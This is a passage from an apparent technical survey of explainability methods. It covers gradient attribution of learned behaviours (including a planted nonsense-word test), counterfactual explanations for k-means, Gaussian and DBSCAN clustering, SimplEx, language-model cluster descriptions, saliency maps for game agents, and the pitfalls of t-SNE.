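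They also traced how a simulated car learned to slow down behind another vehicle. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had seemed good, or another action had seemed bad, almost regardless of the traffic. Later, the most influential records came from similar situations, in which the car was close behind another. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and the pattern faded. An explanation by similar cases would therefore have been most accurate in the middle of training.

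When Hu and colleagues removed the harmful records from a single round and repeated the update, performance consistently improved. When they did this in every round, agents matched standard training in 20% to 67% fewer rounds. Removing records at random made training worse, so the gain did not come simply from using less data. However, they tried several removal rates and reported the best. When they trained a language model to write less toxic text, removing harmful records halved the work per round and more than halved the number of rounds, cutting the total time to about a quarter.

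These experiments are good evidence that the scores identify records that hinder learning within a round. They don't show which experience taught a finished agent a particular habit, since the agent may have learned it hundreds of rounds earlier. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning.

### A planted behaviour

Testing whether gradient scores can find the source of a habit requires a habit whose source is known. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, October 2026) released BehaviorTrace, a set of tools and data for this purpose. The experiment teaches a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to answer prompts containing the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another nonsense word, "QZXBT".

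The model first saw ten written examples that hinted at the association. Then, during the first 200 of 1,000 reinforcement-learning steps, half of its answers could earn an 8-point bonus for containing QZXBT. An attribution method should find the answers that received the bonus. Three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that used QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts.

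Nautiyal had checked the cause in an earlier, closely matched setup, where the bonus continued throughout training. Retraining without the rewarded answers reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points on three seeds. Removing the same number of other answers at random didn't reduce it.

The gradient methods seemed to work at first. If n answers had received the bonus, Nautiyal took the top n answers from each ranking and calculated what share of them had received it.

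| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behaviour | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The method in the second row uses no information about the behaviour and ranks answers only by how strongly each one's training step changed the model. It still reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat the best targeted method on two of the three seeds.

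The explanation lies in the training algorithm, GRPO. For each prompt, the model writes a group of four answers, and the algorithm converts their rewards r into advantages:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If all four answers earn 0, the model learns nothing from the group. If one earns the bonus, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 8, and the advantages are about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and 1.7. The planted bonus therefore creates large gradients, and sorting the steps by gradient size finds the ones that contain it. The same sorting would work for any question about those steps.

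All the answers in a step also shared one stored gradient, so no method could distinguish rewarded from unrewarded answers within the same step. Among the early steps that changed the model, every method was within 3 percentage points of chance. A baseline modelled on the recent-batch approach of Hu and colleagues found none of the rewarded answers in the full ranking, because it covered only late answers and the bonus had ended long before.

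### What survived the controls

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each answer, using new answers from models saved at step 100, and tested whether a method could rank an answer containing QZXBT above one from the same group without it. This is easier than finding the answers that taught the behaviour, since an answer can contain the word without having done so.

By then, 82% to 93% of answers contained QZXBT, so an answer without it was unusual for the model. Ranking answers by the probability the model assigned to their words did at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal corrected for this, the results varied between seeds. The figures below show the percentage of pairs ranked correctly; guessing would give 50%.

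| Ranking, after the correction | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 48.6% | 62.4% | 62.9% |
| Size of the gradient | 72.6% | 52.4% | 73.7% |

On a new set of answers from the same seed-1 model, the score for direction fell from 62.4% to 52.6%, which is no longer distinguishable from guessing. A researcher with only one of these samples could have reported success or failure, depending on which sample it was.

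One signal held on all three seeds. Nautiyal took the gradient of just the tokens (pieces of text) that spell QZXBT, rather than of the whole answer, and compared it with a target gradient for producing the word. When the target came from places where the word occurred in real answers, the cosine similarities were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. When the target came from placing the word artificially at the start of a reply, the similarities were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. The signal disappears in the gradient of the whole answer, probably because most of a long answer has nothing to do with the behaviour.

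This is a lead for further work, not yet a way of finding causes. A text search would also find QZXBT. Attribution would be far more useful for a habit such as flattery, which is spread over many words and may come from data that don't look flattering. The experiment covers one small model and one algorithm. The problem with gradient size depends on how GRPO rescales rewards, so it may differ with PPO.

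### Tests for an attribution claim

BehaviorTrace includes a checklist that would apply to many gradient methods:

- The method should beat a ranking by gradient size alone, and one by how probable the model finds each answer.
- The data should leave room to do better than chance. They don't if all the answers in a step share one gradient.
- The stored gradients should cover the weights involved in the behaviour. An early version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient, which left out the trigger words completely.
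- The target should come from places where the behaviour really occurs.
- The result should hold over several training runs and several samples of answers.

The most direct test is to retrain without the items that the method identifies as responsible, then compare the result with retraining after removing the same number of items at random. Nautiyal used this test to check the planted cause. For an online learner, the evaluator also has to state whether later data stayed fixed or the changed learner collected new data.

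Few people outside the developer's team can run these tests. Deshmukh and colleagues' method requires the training data and one new agent per group, while the gradient methods require network weights saved during training. Even the developer may not have kept enough of this material. Nautiyal had to generate new answers for the second set of tests because the training logs contained only hashes, short codes from which nobody can recover the original text.

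## Explaining clusters and learned representations without labels

When researchers deliberately build a behaviour into a model, they know what a correct explanation should include. They have no known correct answer when an algorithm sorts ten thousand motorway drives into groups. If a user asks why one drive is in group A, the literal answer is that k-means puts every drive in the group with the nearest centre. That rule applies to every drive, so it explains very little about this one.

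More specific questions do have answers, such as what would move the drive into group B, which features or which other drives account for its position, and what the members of group A have in common. The answers are true or false of one particular clustering, whether or not it is the best way to divide the drives.

Earlier work mostly explained whole clusterings, typically with a decision tree that reproduces the groups. *Counterfactual Explanations for k-Means and Gaussian Clustering* (Vardakas, Pitoura and colleagues, 2025) explains why a single item was assigned to its group by finding the smallest change that would put it in a different one.

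### The shortest way into another group

Suppose k-means has found two groups with centres c₁ and c₂, and a drive x is in the first. The border between the groups consists of all points equally far from both centres. It is at right angles to the line joining the centres, so the shortest route to it runs parallel to that line:

$$x'=x+t\,(c_2-c_1)$$

To find t, set the squared distances from x′ to the two centres equal. The terms in t² cancel, which leaves

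$$\|x-c_1\|^2+2t\,\|c_2-c_1\|^2=\|x-c_2\|^2$$

and therefore

$$t=\frac{\|x-c_2\|^2-\|x-c_1\|^2}{2\,\|c_2-c_1\|^2}$$

Let the first feature be the number of overtakes per ten kilometres and the second the number of times the driver braked hard. The centres are c₁ = (0,0) and c₂ = (4,0), and the drive is x = (1,1). Its squared distances to the centres are 2 and 10, so t = (10 − 2)/(2 × 16) = 0.25 and x′ = (2,1). With slightly more than two overtakes instead of one, the drive would have been in the second group. Braking doesn't affect the grouping because both centres have the same value for it.

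The point (2,1) is an exact tie between the two groups, so it isn't a good example of either. Vardakas and colleagues add a plausibility factor ε that moves the answer further into the target group. For k-means, this means adding ε/2 to t, so if ε is 0.2, the answer becomes (2.4,1). They show the effect on small images of handwritten digits, which k-means had sorted into ten groups. When they started from an image of a zero, the nearest point on the border of a group made up mostly of twos looked like a blend of a zero and a two. With larger values of ε, it became a clear two.

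Users can also fix features that cannot change. The route then uses only the free features, and the formula for t divides by the squared distance between the centres in those features alone. If the second centre were at (4,2), the unrestricted answer for the same drive would be (1.8,1.4), a move of about 0.9. With the number of overtakes fixed, the answer would be (1,3), a move of 2. With the original centres, fixing the overtakes leaves no answer, because changing the braking changes the squared distance to both centres by the same amount.

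If there are more than two groups, the method computes an answer for each destination group and keeps the nearest. A user who asks about one particular destination needs an extra check, because the answer may fall in another group. For example, with a third centre at (3,2), the point (2,1) would belong to the third group, although it is on the border between the first two.

Gaussian clustering describes each group by a centre, a spread in each direction and a share of the data. The border between two groups is where their weighted densities are equal, and it is usually curved. A narrow group can lie inside a wide one, so an item can leave the narrow group in any direction. No simple formula gives the nearest point on the border, but the problem reduces to one equation in one unknown, which a computer solves numerically. Depending on the groups' spreads and the fixed features, that equation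 can have one solution, several or none.

Vardakas and colleagues compared their method with two general methods for classifiers, which they ran on a classifier with the same border between groups. Their method generally found smaller changes and took less than a millisecond, while DiCE took up to 0.7 seconds and the other method took between one and twelve minutes. For k-means, their formula gives the smallest possible change. The method needs only the description of the groups, so the original data can stay private.

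The formula's weakness is that it changes every free feature in which the centres differ, so a drive with 38 features might need 38 small adjustments. Measuring change as the sum of absolute differences would avoid this for two k-means groups, because the border between them is flat and the shortest route to it would then change only the free feature in which the centres differ most.

### Guiding the search when there is no formula

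Many clustering algorithms offer no formula for the border. Spagnol, Sokol and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Clustering Models*, adapt BayCon, a method that proposes changed versions of an item, scores them and uses the scores to decide where to look next. The score is a product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

$$F=S_f\cdot S_x\cdot S_y$$

S_f is the share of features left unchanged, S_x is the similarity to the original item, and S_y depends on the group. In BayCon, S_y is 1 if the candidate has reached the target group and 0 if it hasn't. A candidate just short of the border therefore scores the same as one that has moved in the wrong direction. When the target group is far away, every candidate may score 0, so the scores can't guide the search towards it.

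Spagnol and colleagues replace this hard score with a soft one. For k-means, it depends on the candidate's distance d from the target centre:

$$S_y=1-\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

Here d_min and d_max are the distances from the centre to the group's nearest and farthest members. If these are 1 and 5, a candidate at distance 4 scores 0.25 and one at distance 2 scores 0.75. Candidates beyond distance 5 still score 0, so the guidance begins only near the group.

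A more general version doesn't need centres. It trains a classifier on a fifth of each group's members, including both typical members and members that the typical ones represent poorly. It then uses the classifier's probability for the target group as S_y.

They tried this on five data sets, using k-means and HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense regions. For each pairing of data set and algorithm, they picked ten items and tried three times to explain each one. The table gives the share of attempts that produced a counterfactual.

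| Data and algorithm | Hard score | Soft score made for the algorithm | General soft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, k-means | 67% | 90% | 90% |
| Chemical biodegradation, k-means | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine, k-means | 77% | 100% | 90% |
| Customers, HDBSCAN | 63% | 77% | 100% |
| Lost customers, HDBSCAN | 57% | 80% | 67% |
| Wine, HDBSCAN | 93% | 97% | 100% |

The general soft score never did worse than the hard one, and its answers were about as close to the original items. On the customer data, the search took about 4 seconds on average to find a first answer with the soft score, compared with 21 with the hard one. But each row is based on ten items, and the rise from 57% to 67% represents three more successful attempts. The searches also ran only between the two largest groups in each data set. Spagnol and colleagues did not test the explanations on users.

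### Groups of any shape

DBSCAN, an older algorithm related to HDBSCAN, can find groups shaped like a horseshoe. It has two settings, a radius r and a minimum count. An item is a *core point* if at least the minimum number of items, including itself, lie within r of it. Core points within r of each other belong to the same group, and any other item within r of a core point joins that point's group as a border point. DBSCAN labels the remaining, isolated items as noise.

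This procedure labels only the items in the data set, but a counterfactual is an invented item. Adding it and running DBSCAN again could change the groups. If the minimum count is four, the new item might raise a neighbour's count from three to four and make it a core point, which could merge two groups or create another.

*ExDBSCAN* (Matthews, Zimek and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original clustering fixed, so it explains the groups the user already has. It adds a rule that a new point belongs to a group if it lies within a distance r of one of the group's core points. Being close to a border point is not enough, because DBSCAN doesn't extend groups through border points.

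To move an item p into a group, their method picks one of the group's core points, q, at distance d. It then moves p towards q and stops at distance r:

$$p'=p+\frac{d-r}{d}\,(q-p)$$

If p = (0,0), q = (5,0) and r = 2, the counterfactual is (3,0). For a drive that DBSCAN labelled as noise, such a counterfactual would show what would have made it part of a group.

Users may want several different answers, so the method chooses a set of core points V₁, V₂, … that makes this total small:

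$$E=\sum_{i<j}\frac{1}{D(V_i,V_j)}+\sum_i d(p,V_i)^2$$

The first sum penalises core points that are close together, and the second favours core points near p. D is the length of the shortest path between two core points through the group's other core points, so the tips of a horseshoe count as far apart even if the gap between them is small. The method picks the core point nearest p first and then adds one point at a time. Suppose one candidate is 0.1 from the first choice and has a squared distance of 4 from p, while another is 2 away and has a squared distance of 6. The first candidate would add 10 + 4 = 14 to the total and the second would add 0.5 + 6 = 6.5, so the method takes the second.

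Matthews and colleagues tested ExDBSCAN on 30 data sets, requesting ten counterfactuals at a time. All its counterfactuals reached the target group, as its construction guarantees, while BayCon's success rate ranged from 0% to 93%. BayCon's closest counterfactuals were sometimes nearer to the original item, but it tended to find counterfactuals only for the easier cases. A version of ExDBSCAN that picks core points at random is a fairer comparison because it has the same guarantee. On average, the full method's counterfactuals were closer to the original item than this version's on 19 data sets, farther on seven and equally close on four.

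The guarantee is also limited because the added rule can put a point in two groups at once. Core points of different groups are always more than r apart, but if two of them are 1.5r apart, a point halfway between them is within r of both. A counterfactual can therefore enter the new group without leaving the old one.

The variety scores are also puzzling. Matthews and colleagues define the score as the determinant of a matrix with ones on its diagonal, and for ordinary distances that determinant cannot exceed 1. ExDBSCAN scores as high as 7.9, while every other method scores below 1, so the methods may not have been scored on the same scale.

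### What an unnamed vector depends on

Explaining a representation poses a different problem because attribution methods divide responsibility for a single number among the input's features, while an encoder, the network that produces a representation, returns a vector of unnamed numbers.

*Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* turns the vector into one number by comparing it with itself. Let f be the encoder and x the item to explain. Keep f(x) fixed, vary the input x̃, and calculate

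$$g_x(\tilde{x})=\langle f(x),f(\tilde{x})\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. Any additive attribution method can then explain g as if it were a classifier's output.

Suppose a drive has the representation (2,1), so g starts at 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. Replacing the drive's speed with an average value changes the representation to (1,1) and lowers g to 3. Replacing only its lane position changes the representation to (2,0.5) and lowers g to 4.5, so speed matters more by this simple test. With some attribution methods, the feature scores add up to the squared length of f(x), here 5, minus a constant.

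The single number g does not reflect every change in the representation. If replacing a feature moved the representation from (2,1) to (1,3), g would still be 5, even though the vector would have moved farther than in either of the other cases. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a feature does not affect the representation than a high score is that it does.

The paper tests the scores on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and photographs. Masking the highest-scoring pixels or time steps moved the representations much more than masking random ones. This supports the ranking of the most important features, but doesn't show that people can use it.

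The paper also examines encoders trained to make each number stand for one property, such as an object's size, which might avoid the problem. It maps the pixels that affect each number. For simple drawn shapes, stronger pressure to separate the properties made the maps more alike, probably because an object's size and position can both be read from its edges, so the same pixels matter for both.

The same paper scores training examples as well as features. One approach estimates how the model's loss on the item being explained would change if a given example had been missing from training. It counts only the effect of changes to the encoder's weights, because many encoders are trained with a second network that developers later discard. Another approach looks for training examples with similar representations. In the tests, the highest-scoring examples shared the item's true category much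 more often than the lowest-scoring ones, although the encoders had never seen the categories. The similarity approach usually did better, but this test favours similar examples and doesn't show which examples shaped the encoder.

### Rebuilding an item from known examples

A doctor may find it easier to understand a new patient as a mixture of patients they already know. Crabbé, Imrie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples*, developed a method called SimplEx that does this with representations. The user chooses a set of known examples, the *corpus*, with representations h₁, h₂, and so on. SimplEx looks for weights that rebuild the new item's representation h:

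$$h\approx\sum_c w_c h_c,\qquad w_c\ge 0,\qquad \sum_c w_c=1$$

Suppose a new item has the representation h = (2,1), and three known examples are at (0,0), (4,0) and (4,4). Only the third example has a second coordinate above zero, so its weight must be 1/4. The first coordinate then requires 4w₂ + 1 = 2, so w₂ = 1/4. The weights sum to 1, which leaves 1/2 for the first example. The new item is therefore half the first example and a quarter each of the other two.

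Mixtures of these three examples fill the triangle between them. A representation at (2,3) lies outside the triangle, and the nearest mixture is (2.5,2.5), about 0.7 away. This distance, called the *residual*, is a useful warning that the known examples don't cover the new item.

If the model's last step is linear, applying the same weights to the examples' outputs also reconstructs the model's output. If the three examples have outputs of 10, 20 and 40, the mixture's output is 5 + 5 + 10 = 20. SimplEx can also trace the mixture back to individual features of the known examples. It needs access to the model's representations, so it can't explain a system that provides only final answers.

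In tests on a model of prostate cancer mortality and one that recognises digits, SimplEx needed about five examples for an accurate reconstruction and was more accurate than averaging the nearest neighbours. Crabbé and colleagues then applied the cancer model, trained on American patients, to British ones, who were generally older and had less advanced disease. With an American corpus, large residuals identified the British patients better than the alternatives did, though some patients from the two countries were too alike to separate.

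The choice of corpus can change the conclusion. For one British patient whom the model misclassified, it had correctly classified the similar patients from the American corpus, which would have reassured a doctor. But it had also misclassified the most heavily weighted patient from the British corpus.

Even with a fixed corpus, the weights may not be unique. With a fourth example at (0,4), the point (2,1) is also a mixture of 25% of the first example, 50% of the second and 25% of the fourth. This mixture doesn't use the example at (4,4), which had a weight of 25% before. Both mixtures are exact, so a user shouldn't read a weight as the only possible measure of an example's importance.

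### Descriptions written by language models

None of these methods names the groups. Analysts used to do so by reading through the members of each group, and language models now do it in seconds. In *LangLasso* (Buchmüller, Collaris and colleagues, 2026), a user draws a loop around a group on a two-dimensional map of the data, and GPT-5-mini describes how the group differs from the rest.

Buchmüller and colleagues compared three kinds of input: summary statistics, a 20% sample of the data, and all the data. The statistics gave the most accurate descriptions, and the figures in them stayed the same when the researchers repeated the request. For one group of bank customers, for example, the description correctly gave an average balance of €781, compared with €1,612 for everyone else. Descriptions based on the sample used vague phrases such as "much more common", and one of them left out the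 balance. The full data exceeded the model's input limit for two of the four data sets.

With all three inputs, the model did not detect that one group of penguins contained several species. The test was hard because the data's six features did not include species. But the result shows how a fluent description can make a mixed group sound like a natural one.

An intruder test checks whether a group is coherent. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), GPT-4.1 was given four sentences from one group and one from another, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 94.6% of the time when the four were typical members and the intruder came from a random group. With random members and an intruder from the closest group, it was right 72.4% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. The choice of examples therefore greatly affects how coherent a group appears.

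An intruder test doesn't involve the description, so a group can pass it and still be badly described. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which groups summaries of conversations with AI systems, adds a second test in which a model is given several summaries from one group and picks the matching description from a list. A stricter version tests the descriptions on texts that weren't used to write them. In *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet described 64 groups, using typical members of each group and examples from neighbouring groups. A language model then used the descriptions to sort new texts and put 56% in the right group, compared with 1.6% expected from guessing.

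When one language model writes the descriptions and another does the sorting, the two may share associations that people don't. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) instead had people match groups of scientific papers to one of four labels. Two annotators chose the same label for 38 of 50 groups. Such agreement shows that people read the labels similarly, but not that the labels are right.

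Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Much Structure Do LLMs Need?*, measured how much of the original grouping a set of descriptions preserves. They started from 100 published reviews that had grouped scientific papers by shared references. For each review, they repeated the database search, grouped the papers again and had a language model write descriptions. They then assigned every paper to the description closest in meaning and compared the result with the actual groups, using a score where 0 is the match expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match.

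| Material given to the writer | Median score |
|---|---|
| Search query only | 0.05 |
| All papers, not grouped | 0.08 |
| All papers, already grouped | 0.18 |
| Ten central papers from each group | 0.16 |
| Human descriptions from the original reviews | 0.05 |

The model did better at describing existing groups than at working out the groups itself. Even its best score was low, partly because papers can share references without sharing a topic. All its descriptions were close in meaning to the human ones, even those based only on the search query, so similarity to an expert's description is poor evidence that a description fits its group.

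The experts described the groups in their own reviews, but Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez scored their texts against groups rebuilt from a new search. The low human score may therefore reflect differences between the two sets of groups rather than bad writing.

### When a rerun changes the explanation

The same can happen without any new data, because k-means starts from arbitrary centres. Suppose k-means has to form two groups from four equally large bunches of drives at (0,0), (4,0), (0,4) and (4,4). One run may split them by overtakes, with centres at (0,2) and (4,2), and another by braking, with centres at (2,0) and (2,4). The two results are equally good by k-means's own measure.

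For the drive at (1,1), the nearest point on the border in the first run is (2,1), so the explanation is that one more overtake would have changed the drive's group. In the second run the nearest point is (1,2), so the explanation is one more hard braking. Each explanation is exactly right for its own run and wrong for the other. A better method of finding counterfactuals would not help, because the formula has already found the best answer in both cases.

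Learned representations vary as well. *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models* compares encoders trained on the same digits for different tasks, such as removing noise or filling in missing parts. The correlations between their maps of important pixels were only 0.31 to 0.44, about as high as those between where two people look in a picture. For the most important training examples, the correlations between the encoders trained without labels were 0.10 to 0.12. Because the encoders had different tasks, these figures don't show how much would change if the same training were repeated.

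ExDBSCAN holds the clustering fixed, which keeps an explanation tied to the groups the user asked about but can't show whether those groups would reappear if the clustering were run again. Data that arrive later cause a similar problem. Spagnol and colleagues repeat a warning from HDBSCAN's developers that the placement of new items can drift unless the model is retrained periodically.

One way to check such an explanation is to repeat the clustering with different starting points and slightly different samples of the data, applying the same change each time. Group numbers are arbitrary, so the groups must be matched across runs by their members. If one more overtake moves the drive to the matching group in 19 out of 20 runs, the explanation probably reflects a real pattern in the data. If this happens in only half the runs, the user should know that before acting on the explanation.

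## Visual explanations: highlighted inputs, maps and policy diagrams

Visual explanations can highlight the parts of a game screen that matter to an agent, plot thousands of states on a plane, or show a whole policy as a flow chart. People read these pictures quickly, but often infer more from them than the underlying calculation supports.

### Blurring part of the screen

A *saliency map* is a copy of the input with its most influential parts highlighted. Early maps for game-playing agents used gradients and were hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead blur one small patch of the screen at a time and measure how much the agent's output changes. For a screen I and a patch centred on pixel (i,j), the altered screen is

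$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M$$

A is a blurred copy of the whole screen, and M is a mask that is strongest at (i,j) and fades out around it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of the patch is

$$S_\pi=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert u(I)-u(I')\rVert^2$$

where u is the list of scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities. If blurring the ball changes the scores from (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 1), its saliency is ½ × (4 + 0 + 1) = 2.5. The same calculation with the agent's estimate of future reward shows what matters to that estimate. Testing every fifth pixel in both directions on an 80-by-80 screen takes 256 runs of the network. The method needs no gradients, but it does need the scores as well as the chosen action.

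In the table-tennis game Pong, one agent won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. Greydanus and colleagues first thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the agent lined up the shot, the map highlighted little besides the agent's paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a fixed routine that worked because this opponent was completely predictable. That is plausible, but they report no test against a different opponent.

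Agents with a known flaw provided better evidence. These agents learned to copy an expert from screens on which a few added pixels revealed the expert's most likely move, while control agents saw random values in those pixels. Both kinds of agent played alike, but their saliency maps clearly differed. After watching videos of one agent of each kind, 35% of 31 students picked the control agent as the more robust. After seeing the same videos with saliency maps, 58% did.

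### Which features explain this action?

Blurring can change the agent's output for reasons unrelated to the action being explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives a chess example in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's queen and rook. Removing White's queen makes every move worse, so older methods highlight it even though it has no part in the trap. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move attractive, so one of the older methods highlights that pawn too.

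Their method, SARFA, therefore has two requirements. *Specificity* means that removing a feature should affect the chosen action â more than the others. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares and measures how much the share of â falls:

$$P(s,\hat a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}},\qquad \Delta p=P(s,\hat a)-P(s',\hat a)$$

*Relevance* means that removing the feature should leave the other actions' values, relative to one another, much as they were. SARFA calculates shares among the other actions alone, before and after the removal, and measures the difference D between the two sets (their Kullback–Leibler divergence). The final score S is high only if Δp and K are both high:

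$$K=\frac{1}{1+D},\qquad S=\frac{2K\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

Suppose the car's Q-values are 2 for moving right, 1 for keeping its lane and 0 for moving left.

| Feature removed | New Q-values (right, keep, left) | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 1, 0, −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exit | 0, 1, 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Car in the left lane | 2, 1, 4 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The last row also shows a limitation of SARFA. The car in the left lane is the best answer to "why didn't it overtake?", because the agent would have overtaken if the car hadn't been there. SARFA suits the question "why did it move right?" better, and it scores the car below the exit because removing the car mainly changes the value of an action the agent didn't take.

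The map also depends on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten can change it even though the best policy stays the same. With Q-values of 18.1 and 5.42, the share of moving right is above 99.99%. Removing a feature worth 5 points to that action would reduce its share only to 99.95%, so the map would hardly show the feature.

Puri and colleagues list further limitations of SARFA. It works by removing features, so it cannot highlight an empty square that makes a chess move possible. Some removals also create impossible states. SARFA tests features one at a time, so it can miss two lorries that each block the same lane, because removing either one changes nothing.

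In the SARFA study, chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps and 57% with no map. The maps can therefore help people find good moves, but the study didn't test whether people understood the agent. It also compared the maps with the pieces that strong players considered important. A chess engine could choose the same move for other reasons, and a map that showed those reasons would score badly in this comparison.

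### Moving objects instead of pixels

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed how researchers used saliency maps of agents. It found 46 claims about agents' behaviour in 11 papers. Of these, 40 went beyond what the map showed to propose an explanation, and only three had further experimental support.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims on agents they had trained. Blurred patches never occur in the games, so the researchers used versions that let them move objects and produce proper screens. Each claim had to specify the highlighted object, what the agent had supposedly learned about it, and the resulting behaviour.

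The first claim came from Breakout, where a player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Maps often highlight a gap in the wall, so people infer that the agent aims at these "tunnels". If so, the highlighting should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the highlighting weakened when the bricks moved left, strengthened when they moved right, and also changed when the researchers mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. This refutes the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general, though the agent may still aim at a tunnel in the usual place.

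In the maze game Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues held the score fixed, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, often because it died early. The score therefore mattered, as the maps suggested. But the pattern of saliency stayed almost the same however well the agent played, so it couldn't show how the agent used the score.

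The third claim was that the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies, because enemies close to the player seemed more salient to people watching the videos. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

A saliency map can help researchers choose which object to test next, but it cannot prove what the agent takes that object to be, why the object matters, or that the agent would respond the same way elsewhere.

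### Can a calculation check the map?

Other checks don't require a specially built game. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) applies two such checks to five methods on four games. The first scrambles the network's weights to test whether the map depends on what the agent has learned. If the map stays the same, it can't explain the agent's decisions. The second degrades the input, starting with the most highlighted areas, and measures how quickly the agent's output changes.

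The second check has a weakness, because it alters the input much as the saliency methods do. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, warns that such results depend on the size of the altered areas, what replaces them and which output the evaluator measures. It also notes that looking at a map is not enough to show that it is faithful.

Ideally, researchers would test maps on a system whose workings they know completely. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) built two copies of the Atari console that exactly reproduce the memory and screen of a standard emulator on 64 games. The copies also supply approximate gradients, so researchers can estimate which byte of a game's code affects a given pixel and check the estimate against the known mechanism. So far, Maier and colleagues have demonstrated this for the path from the joystick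 to the screen. Only the console's mechanism is known, and the network that plays the game remains opaque.

Saliency can also be used as a measurement instead of a picture. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to track what agents respond to throughout training. With numbers, readers are less likely to see patterns that aren't there, like the one with the enemies in Amidar, but the numbers still don't show why an object matters.

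### Flattening data into two dimensions

Saliency maps explain single decisions. To get an overview of a whole data set, analysts often use t-SNE or UMAP, which turn long lists of numbers into points on a plane. t-SNE starts from the original data and calculates how strongly each point i counts another point j as a neighbour:

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\ne i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

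If a point has only two others near it, at distances 1 and 2, and 2σ² = 1, they get 95% and 5%. The user sets the *perplexity*, roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm adjusts σ for each point to match. It averages the two directions to get p_ij, calculates similar strengths q_ij for the points on the plane, and moves those points to reduce

$$\sum_{i\ne j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

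Drawing close neighbours far apart increases this sum a lot, while errors in the distance between remote points add little. A t-SNE plot therefore tends to keep neighbours together, but the width of the gap between two groups means little. Group sizes are also unreliable, because σ is larger where the data are sparse. With a low perplexity, even an evenly spread cloud of data can appear as separate clumps.

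Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, explain why a t-SNE plot cannot show how strong a grouping is. Adding the same constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula for p by the same factor, so p does not change. For example, if members of the same group are 1 apart and members of two different groups are 3 apart, the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 makes them 100 and 108, so the distances become 10 and about 10.4. The groups are now barely separated, but t-SNE produces exactly the same plots for both sets of distances.

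The *silhouette score* measures this loss. If a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b. In this example it falls from 0.67 to 0.04. Bergam and colleagues prove that a plot with two perfectly separated groups can come from data whose score is arbitrarily close to zero.

They also obtained strikingly different plots from nearly identical data, by starting with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changing the distances by no more than about 1%. With two groups of high-dimensional data, adding a single point at the overall mean destroyed the visible grouping. They prove that t-SNE cannot show one point as extremely far from all the others. In practice, it often drew distant outliers inside a group, which is a serious problem for anyone using the plot to look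 for unusual cases.

Some plots are trustworthy, because earlier proofs show that t-SNE separates groups that are round and far enough apart in the original data. The shift by a constant also preserves the order of distances, so such a plot can correctly show which points are nearer while exaggerating how much nearer they are.

UMAP has similar problems. *DRtool* (2025) warns that both t-SNE and UMAP often show groups where none exist. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cites work in which changing t-SNE's exaggeration setting produced a range of maps that included UMAP's. Agreement between a t-SNE plot and a UMAP plot is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is real. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between groups in plots that don't preserve those distances.

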